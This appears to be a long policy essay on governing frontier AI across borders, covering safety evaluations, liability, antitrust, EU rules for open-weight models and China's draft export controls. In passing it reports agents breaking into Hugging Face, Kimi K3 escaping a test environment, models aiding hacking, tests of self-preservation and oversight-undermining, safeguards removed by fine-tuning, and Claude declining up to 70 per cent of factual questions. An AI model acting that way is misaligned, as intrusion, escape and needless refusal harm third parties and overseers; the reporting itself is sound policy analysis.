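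The accord's wording does extend to outsiders in one respect, describing the controls as something that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should have, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The six signatories can commit only themselves, so for B this is an opinion about what a responsible firm does, though a court might later find it useful.

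### When laboratories test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results on 27 August. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, and relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and ability to undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini about as well behaved as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as planning attacks. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were good at following the correct instruction when instructions conflicted but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

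In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but got more answers wrong. Which result is better depends on how much worse an invented fact is than a refusal, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on that. OpenAI could report what Claude did, but to judge whether Claude was safe enough, the companies would have needed a standard they both accepted.

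Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up any of its own tests or let the other decide on a release, and all the models in the joint tests were already on sale. Access also depended on goodwill. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, although OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint tests.

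The next step came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Hungary has proposed that the EU put its own safety teams inside frontier laboratories (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

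Evaluators embedded in a company could learn much more than outsiders with an API, such as which tests the company ran but left out of its report. But a company can promise access without agreeing to follow the evaluators' conclusions, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has undertaken to accept what evaluators at the other conclude. Embedding also makes independence harder to judge. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and controls what they publish, they would count as part of the company under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

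Both arrangements are exchanges of access and information. Recognition would go further. For example, OpenAI would skip a test of a new model because Anthropic had already run it. The companies have little reason to agree to this, since each would be giving a competitor the power to delay its products. A shared independent evaluator would be easier for them to accept.

### How private practice can bind a refuser

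Private standards can reach a firm that never agreed to them if a court, a customer, an insurer or a legislature adopts them.

In negligence cases, American courts ask whether a firm took the care that a reasonable firm would have taken. Common practice is evidence of this but does not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. Tug owners did not yet generally supply radios, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable because radios were cheap and an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

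The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If an outside evaluation costs $2m and would reduce the chance of a $1bn accident by half a percentage point, its expected benefit is $5m. Leaving it out therefore looks negligent, especially if most of B's competitors pay for one.

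The victim would also have to prove that the evaluation would have prevented the accident. The lenient evaluator from the earlier example catches 70 per cent of dangerous models. If B would have acted on a warning 60 per cent of the time, the chance that the evaluation would have prevented the accident is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. Civil courts normally require more than 50 per cent, so B would probably win. With the strict evaluator, which catches 90 per cent, the chance is 54 per cent and B would probably lose.

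The same rule limits what A gains from signing. A can cite the Code as evidence that it took care, but a court could find that the Code's standards were too low.

A contract binds only those who agree to it, and only to its terms. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard nevertheless get millions of shops to follow a private data-security standard. Most of these shops sign with a payment processor rather than with the networks, and the processor passes on the requirement.

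Hackers stole card data from Spec's, a Texan chain of liquor shops. The card networks charged its processor, First Data, which withheld $6.2m from the chain to cover the bill. In *Spec's Family Partners v. First Data* (2019), a federal appeals court sided with the chain because its contract did not make it liable for such losses.

Cloud providers could use contracts in the same way. If B's provider required every developer to run the Code's evaluations, B would have to run them, renegotiate or move its model. A vaguer clause requiring "industry-standard testing" might commit B to much less than the provider intended.

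An American insurer can usually cancel a policy retroactively if the applicant made a false statement that mattered to the insurer's decision to offer coverage. In 2022, Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. Travelers said the company used it only to protect its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

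An insurer could ask B whether it follows the Code or has an outside evaluator, and charge more or refuse cover if the answer is no. B would breach nothing by truthfully answering no. This pressure works only if B needs insurance, either because a customer, investor or law requires it or because B could not pay for an accident itself. It is weakest against the largest firms, which can cover many of their own losses.

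**Legislation.** A legislature can write a private standard into law, after which it binds everyone the law covers. The main legal questions are whether the law adopts the standard clearly and whether the people bound by the standard can read it. EU law requires cigarette makers to measure tar and nicotine by methods from the International Organization for Standardization, which sells its standards. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged the requirement in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022). The EU's Court of Justice held that the methods bind companies that can get the official text, but that nobody can enforce them against the general public without official publication.

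The White House Accord anticipates this route, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In the EU, the Commission can approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity within the Union". The Act does not explain how approval would affect a firm that refused the Code, and B could still argue that the Act lets it comply by other means. Harmonised standards will probably matter more in the end, because the Code is only a temporary substitute for them.

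Legislation is the only one of the four that can bind B regardless of what B does, as long as B is within the legislature's jurisdiction. B can avoid the others, but it would have to take precautions of its own, change supplier or go without insurance.

### When rivals act together

A cloud provider may generally decide on its own not to host B's model, but if several providers and developers agree to refuse it, they risk breaking antitrust law.

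American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer of gas burners claimed that the American Gas Association had refused it a seal of approval after tests that were not objective and were influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an antitrust violation. A similar case could arise in AI if frontier developers agreed on a safety seal and the large cloud companies agreed not to host any model without it.

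Not every exclusion is illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a shop, and the court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal unless the shop showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. Without that showing, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A seal would therefore be fairly safe from challenge if B could easily do without it, but not if it controlled access to most of the world's AI computing capacity.

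EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is on fair terms. The Code meets most of these conditions, since any provider may sign it and those that don't may comply in other ways. A private agreement to boycott non-signatories would not meet them.

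A safety motive may not make a joint boycott legal. American courts generally ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and they have been reluctant to accept that competition itself is dangerous. It is safer for companies that believe B is a threat to ask the government to act. American antitrust law largely protects them when they lobby for a rule, even one that would hurt a competitor, but it doesn't let them impose the rule themselves.

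Some cooperation between laboratories, such as sharing details of attacks or agreeing on when to stop training, may be worthwhile but legally uncertain. According to the Manhattan Institute, leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. The institute proposes granting one on the condition that laboratories using it release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

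The institute sees this as a trade between security and competition. It wants more American open models because, in the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, and American ones for 36.5 per cent. Under the plan, only firms that chose the benefit would take on an obligation, so B could decline both.

B might still be worse off if the safe harbour were too broad. Protecting the sharing of information about attacks would do B little harm, but protecting joint decisions about whom to supply would remove the legal claim that Radiant Burners had. Congress could avoid this by explicitly excluding boycotts from the safe harbour. The condition itself also raises a safety concern, because it would commit developers in advance to releasing models that do not yet exist. The safety of that commitment would depend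 on how strict the evaluations were.

### Safety or protection for incumbents

The argument for industry standards is strongest where harm falls on outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company, not a customer that could have chosen a more careful supplier. Competition alone does little to prevent such accidents, because a developer that spends an extra month on testing bears the whole cost while others get much of the benefit. A standard lets careful firms test longer without falling as far behind. Developers also know more than regulators about how their systems fail, although Virkkunen said the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

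Critics reply that large firms write standards that suit large firms. If full compliance cost $20m a year whatever the developer's size, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20bn and 20 per cent at one that earns $100m. Martino Lena argues that compliance, and even the meaning of "frontier", still depend partly on the providers' own criteria and internal knowledge, so the AI Office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power. She would make developers disclose choices such as when they stopped testing, without telling them how to choose.

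The record of the EU Code supports this criticism only in part. The Code's best-known critic is Meta, one of the world's largest companies, while its signatories include small firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA. The costliest chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and smaller firms can ask the AI Office for help with parts of it. But signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. B has no seat there, although the AI Office will compare B's measures with the Code.

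The charge is more convincing against the Accord. Six large companies have agreed to develop standards at their own meetings, and those standards may later become law. Firms outside the Accord should be able to read the drafts, object to them and meet the same goal in another way, which would make a standard that happens to suit incumbents much less of a barrier.

### Two firms after the same accident

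Suppose A and B are French companies that both sell models with systemic risk in the EU. During a test, agents from each company break into an electricity network and cut off power to a city.

The Act requires both A and B to report the accident. A has also agreed, under the Code, to report incidents that affect critical infrastructure within two days. B only has to meet the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". If both report on the sixth day, A has broken the Code and will find it hard to explain why a deadline it accepted was unreasonable. B can argue that six days was reasonable in its case, but the AI Office will probably reply that other developers of similar models accepted the two-day deadline.

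Signing can also expose A to legal claims that B avoids because B never promised to follow the Code. If A advertised that it followed the Code but did not, American regulators could treat the advertisement as deceptive when A sold its model in the United States. They have brought such cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a privacy framework.

The Commission might then consider fining each company €30m, and reduce A's fine by a fifth, to €24m, for the Code measures that it did carry out. Officially this is a discount for A rather than a penalty for B, but if nearly every large developer has signed, €24m becomes the usual fine and B pays €6m more. The guidelines tie the discount to the measures a firm has implemented, not to its signature alone. B would have a good argument for the same reduction if it had taken equivalent precautions, but the guidelines do not guarantee it.

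## Developers who release model weights

Refusing to sign a code mainly hurts developers that want customers and still control their models. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of every downloaded copy, and it may have no customers to lose. Governments designed mutual recognition for products such as medicines and telephones, whose makers can change them, recall them or stop selling them. It suits open-weight models poorly, although publishing the weights makes some parts of regulation easier.

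### What a certificate would cover

A certificate describes the model the evaluator tested. The developer of a closed model can make sure customers get that version, and can correct it for everyone at once. With published weights, each user decides what to run, and may compress the model to fit a smaller computer, connect it to different tools, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a modest set of examples.

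An evaluator could identify the tested version by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the model's files. Anyone with a copy of the model could recompute the hash and see whether it matches. This would stop a seller from passing off an altered model as the tested one. But the hash changes if a single number in the files changes, so the certificate would lapse even after harmless edits. Allowing minor changes would require a reliable way to tell which changes are minor.

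Safeguards are a bigger problem. In its account of the EU's Code of Practice, artificialintelligenceact.eu lists filtering, monitoring, refusal training and phased access among the measures that keep a model's risks acceptable. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can leave out the filters, nobody monitors them, and phased access ended when the developer published the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it stays with the model, but users can remove much of it by fine-tuning. (The Paris Call only acknowledges this risk.)

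A cautious evaluator would therefore try to remove the safeguards before testing. A pass based only on the model as released would be much weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

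Mistakes in approving a model also last longer when its weights are public. Suppose a British laboratory passes a model and discovers three months later that it helps people make pathogens. If the model is closed, its developer can switch it off within hours. The EU's enforcement powers include model recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, but a recall of an open model would reach only the copies that the developer or a cooperative website controls.

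Developer D, which publishes its weights from a non-participating state, also gains little from recognition because its model can enter every market without a certificate.

### The AI Act's rules for open models

The AI Act treats many open-weight releases as products on the EU market. Whether it covers a particular release, and which duties apply, depends on several legal questions. The Commission gives its view on most of these in its July 2025 guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

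Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is an indication rather than a strict rule, so a model that can only play chess would not count even if its training took more.

The provider of a model in a public repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the company that runs the repository. Offering a free download counts as placing the model on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service would probably meet this condition. A university that publishes weights with a research paper might not.

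The EU exempts the provider of a free and open-source model from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. A provider based outside the EU also does not need an authorised representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model. The guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or that require large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence would fail this test because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. A developer may place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but it loses the exemption if it charges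 for access to the model.

**Systemic risk.** The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the Act's safety duties, such as evaluating the model. (These include protecting the weights from theft, which loses its purpose once they are public.)

The exemption is based on the idea that an open developer has already shared much of the information the documentation would contain. This is a reasonable ground for reducing paperwork, but sharing information does not make a dangerous model safe. The Act's preamble adds that risks may be harder to address after an open release, which is a reason to involve the Commission earlier.

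The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). This puts them above the EU's threshold but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

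Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than this threshold. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the one-third threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 50 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁹, less than a 200,000th of the threshold. The Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the systemic risk, but its own guidelines would give the modifier a good defence.

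A modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and any new training data. If the new model poses systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

**Integrators.** A company that builds someone else's model into a product is normally the provider of the product, not of the model. Under the guidelines, however, it becomes the provider of the model if it puts the product on the EU market even though the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, both for the model and for products that contain it. D could therefore avoid the Act's duties by writing "not for use in the EU" into its licence, and a French firm that ignored the restriction would take them on.

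The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 mostly postponed duties for high-risk systems. They do not appear to have changed the open-source exemption or how the guidelines allocate responsibility.

### Testing without the developer's consent

Regulators can download published weights and test them without asking the developer, as the American government has repeatedly done with Chinese models.

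The US testing centre CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were also easier to hijack and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

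CAISI does not start from a neutral position. Its DeepSeek evaluation came out of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). The scores may still be right, but a foreign government would want to check them before relying on them. It would also need to be careful when comparing CAISI's reports with each other. A later evaluation by NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, measured what share of Communist Party talking points a model agreed with. It used more questions than the DeepSeek evaluation, so NIST warned that the scores were not directly comparable.

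In May 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had described it as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5. CAISI also concluded the gap between the United States and China was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes this, because an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

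Critics also objected to the choice of tests. CAISI kept two of its nine benchmarks private, and the gap was widest on those two, according to the Russian-language site Takoe Kino. On one, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and V4 Pro about 32. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91.

An innocent explanation for this pattern is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests may be the better measure. But outsiders can't rule out that CAISI chose private tests that suited American models. Because V4 Pro's weights are open, anyone who doubts CAISI's results on the public tests can download the model and repeat them. To check the private results, another trusted institute would have to see the questions.

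The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI took a step in that direction when they tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, using 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

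| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (an earlier Chinese open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Network attack, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

The figures are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with either kind of attack.

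Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is 10 per cent and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), and no company can suspend the attacker's account between attempts. But one success in ten is weak evidence, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to above 40. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

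NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British institute also estimated in July how far open models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. These two overlapping ranges aren't enough to establish one technology executive's claim to NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon disappear.

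CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while the British institute estimated four to seven. The estimates may not conflict, since CAISI covered mathematics, science and reasoning as well as hacking. For a regulator, the exact figure matters less than the rough time available. If a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking ability in January, the British estimate suggests that people may be able to download a comparable model between May and August. A recognition agreement that takes a year to approve a new test would be too slow.

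### From a finding to a duty

After the Kimi K3 test, Moonshot had no obligation to either institute and didn't have to respond to the findings, fix the model or take it down. Testing a model without the developer's consent produces evidence, but the developer has to act on it only if a law requires it.

Under the AI Act, a British or American test could support a European Commission decision that creates duties for Moonshot, a Chinese developer. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities, even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Britain and the EU would not need a recognition agreement, because the Commission would be using the test report as evidence and applying EU law.

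If the developer ignores these duties, a state can turn to people and companies within its reach.

Most users download open models from a few large platforms, above all Hugging Face. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it online. A model placed on the market in breach of the AI Act might count as illegal content, though I know of no court that has decided this. Taking down a popular model's page would make the model harder to find, but users could still share copies directly. When Meta gave researchers limited access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, someone posted the weights on a public forum within about a week.

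**Cloud providers.** The largest models need expensive hardware. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least fifteen of them. Most people would have to rent these, so a state could require cloud companies to ask what customers run or to refuse certain models. But a cloud company can't always see what its customers run, and people can run smaller models without renting hardware, since a model with 8 billion parameters runs on a good laptop.

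**Deployers.** A bank would probably obey an order to stop using D's model, but a criminal would not. Businesses also may not know which model they are using. For example, the coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) made this problem a central part of its 20 November report on Chinese models. It found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

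The simplest disclosure rule would require software vendors to name the model their product is built on. This would cost little, and a hospital could then tell whether a new security warning applies to software it uses. Enforcement would be harder, because a vendor could fine-tune a model and present it as its own. A disclosure rule also puts no duty on the model's original developer.

**Public purchasers.** Governments can refuse to buy a model without showing that it is illegal. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to remove AI from DeepSeek and its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems. A ban worded to cover an app that sends data to China may not cover a copy of the same model on an agency's own servers, because the data stays there.

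Congress also advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight competitor at the price and performance the market demands. If that is right, a good American alternative might do more than a warning to move businesses away from Chinese models.

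The committee chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later spent billions of dollars removing it. Replacing a model is often easier than replacing a mobile phone mast, since a company may only need to change a few lines of code and repeat its tests. But it may be harder to find everywhere a model is used than to locate a carrier's masts.

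### China's draft export rule

The developer's home government has the most power over an open release because it can act before publication. China is the most important case. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts.

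The proposal is still a draft. The public could comment until 15 November, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described it as a proposed amendment on 3 December. But a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register with the ministry.

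Under the draft, exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that only four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. The third is much vaguer because the draft does not specify whose rankings count, or whether they should measure overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model.

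According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), some exports would be illegal outright, including certain AI technology for generating malicious code and models trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as services.

The plan exempts technology already in the public domain, including through an open-source release. New open-source releases of restricted technology may qualify for automatic licences. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the plan in the state newspaper Global Times, describes these licences as "immediate approval upon filing". Akin cautions that the government has not released all the details of these measures.

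The draft is stricter about sharing weights than about selling access to a model. A Chinese company could offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API or app without a licence, but would need one to install it on infrastructure abroad. This distinction fits the aim of keeping valuable technology in China better than it fits the aim of preventing misuse alone, though a company that sells access can at least suspend an abusive customer.

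It is less clear whether publishing weights already requires registration. The announcement lists transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, foreign takeovers, and other cases the ministry may specify. It does not mention open-source releases. But an open-source licence permits people abroad to use the model, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts licences for model weights among the exports that require registration. The registration form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

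Developers seem to be taking the cautious view. In late October a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and upcoming models, Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports.

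Registration does not certify that a model is safe, and Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that it does not amount to authorisation by any other country. The form asks about the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and its value, but not about safety test results, so Norway would have no safety assessment to recognise.

The draft rule gives developers a reason to publish large models before it becomes final, because anything already public would be exempt. If automatic licences work as the government says, developers could keep publishing afterwards with little more than extra paperwork. But a licensing system would let the ministry refuse a release without a new law.

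Some Chinese developers already show signs of caution. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent and Moonshot cut some offensive hacking abilities from new models before release. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the draft, but the firms may have had other reasons, such as earning more from a closed model or avoiding blame for attacks.

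If such changes last, they would do more for Norway's safety than any agreement that China hasn't joined. But Norway could not insist on them, and China could reverse them whenever its interests changed.

### Weighing openness against the risks

Publishing weights makes independent evaluation easier, as the Kimi K3 test shows, and it helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to fend them off, according to The Decoder. Open models can also be cheap. CAISI found V4 Pro less expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, on five of seven tests.

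Open weights also have a political benefit, because a government that runs an open model on its own servers does not depend on another government for continued access to it. When American export controls led to a halt in access to two Anthropic models in June, foreign customers had no copy to fall back on. Countries without a frontier developer therefore have a good reason to oppose a recognition agreement that treats every open release as a threat.

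The risks have also begun to materialise. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who say hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

A particular release should be judged by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes a dangerous model, and someone discovers the mistake after two months. If the model is closed, the danger lasts two months. If it is open, the danger lasts as long as people find the weights useful, perhaps two years. But if another developer would have published an equally dangerous model six months later anyway, the first release adds only about six months of danger, which is three times as much as the closed model rather than twelve times.

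The weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can use it. If each expects a rival to publish within six months, all of them may publish, even though everyone would be safer if they waited. An international agreement could help with this problem, provided it included the developers' home states.

For models well behind the frontier, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks, since attackers already have similar tools. The case for delay is strongest for the first open model that can do something seriously dangerous. Even a few months could help defenders, who could use closed models with the same capability to find and repair weaknesses before the open model is released.

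### Developer D, route by route

Suppose company D earns its money from a paid service in its home country. It uploads a model with 2.4 trillion parameters to Hugging Face under a permissive licence. Training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

D has probably placed the model on the EU market, because the free release advertises D's paid service. The model is above the systemic-risk threshold, so the open-source exemption does not apply. D should notify the Commission, evaluate the model and appoint a representative in the EU. If it does none of this, the Commission can fine D but probably can't collect the fine.

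If D's licence had excluded the EU, the duties would fall on any company that built the model into a product for the EU market. A French start-up could hardly evaluate and secure a model of this size, and would know little about how D trained it. Most law-abiding companies would choose another model. Criminals and people who download the model for their own use would keep using it.

Participating states can test the model whether or not D agrees. If Britain finds that it is good at hacking, Norway can use Britain's report to warn its banks and power companies that same week. Sharing results this way may be the most useful thing recognition can do about D, and it puts no duty on D.

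Norway could then ask Hugging Face to remove the model and order Norwegian cloud companies not to run it. Because the model is so large, these steps would stop many casual users. They would do less against a foreign intelligence service, or against someone who trained a smaller model to imitate D's. Norwegian ministries could also stop buying products that contain the model, but D would lose no revenue, since it earned nothing from those products.

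Only the home government can direct D itself. If D were Chinese and the draft became law unchanged, D would need a licence because its model has more than 2 trillion parameters, and might get one automatically. A home government that shared Norway's concerns could instead require a test of the model with its safeguards removed and delay publication until the model passed.

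## Closing markets to non-participants

Only a developer's home government can stop the developer from publishing a model's weights, and that government may not want to. Other states can't order the government to act, but they can refuse to trade with its companies until it does. No AI agreement in force works this way, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how one could.

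### Certifying countries instead of firms

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI with national regulators. It would certify each country whose laws and regulator meet those standards, but would not certify firms or models. National regulators would inspect the firms, mainly so that the home states of frontier developers would not have to show technical secrets to international inspectors. A country without the staff for this could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but would still impose any penalties itself.

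One possible set of standards would require each country to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed AI firm. The figure for models is now low, at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the proposal expects regulators to adjust it.

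Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Both bans would be national laws, so the IAIO would not need its own enforcement powers. Developer C, which sells access to a closed model from a non-participating state, would lose its customers in participating states no matter how safe its model was, because the certificate depends on C's government.

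*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of the scheme. In the basic version, each participating state chooses whether to restrict trade. Norway might then keep buying C's cheap model and hope other states pressure C's government. In the strong version, the IAIO certifies only countries that have written the restrictions into their own law. Norway would risk its own certificate if it kept buying from C, so states would enforce the ban by default.

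The strong version is harder to launch because governments have to commit at the start. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a large market left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to the basic version or collapse. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with just a few major players and making the import ban one of the standards for certification.

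No government appears to have adopted the plan, but the United States came close to trying the part about hardware. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips freely and largely cut off countries under American arms embargoes, such as China. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 chips each, which a government could double by signing an agreement with the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed. Among other objections, it said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

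Later proposals focus more on chips than on imports. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track chips to verify compliance.

### When staying out costs more than joining

As with fines, an outsider will comply only if its profit in participating markets exceeds the cost. If compliance costs $60m a year, a firm that earns $400m a year in those markets will comply and one that earns $20m will leave. Developer D, which publishes its weights and earns nothing there, can ignore the ban. (Whether it is fair to put C under this pressure is a separate question.)

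The pressure grows with the number of participants. Suppose each firm's earnings are spread across markets in proportion to their size. A firm that earns $500m worldwide will comply once participants make up 12 per cent of the world market, while one that earns $100m will hold out until they make up 60 per cent. A small group of states can therefore influence the largest firms first, if it includes some large markets.

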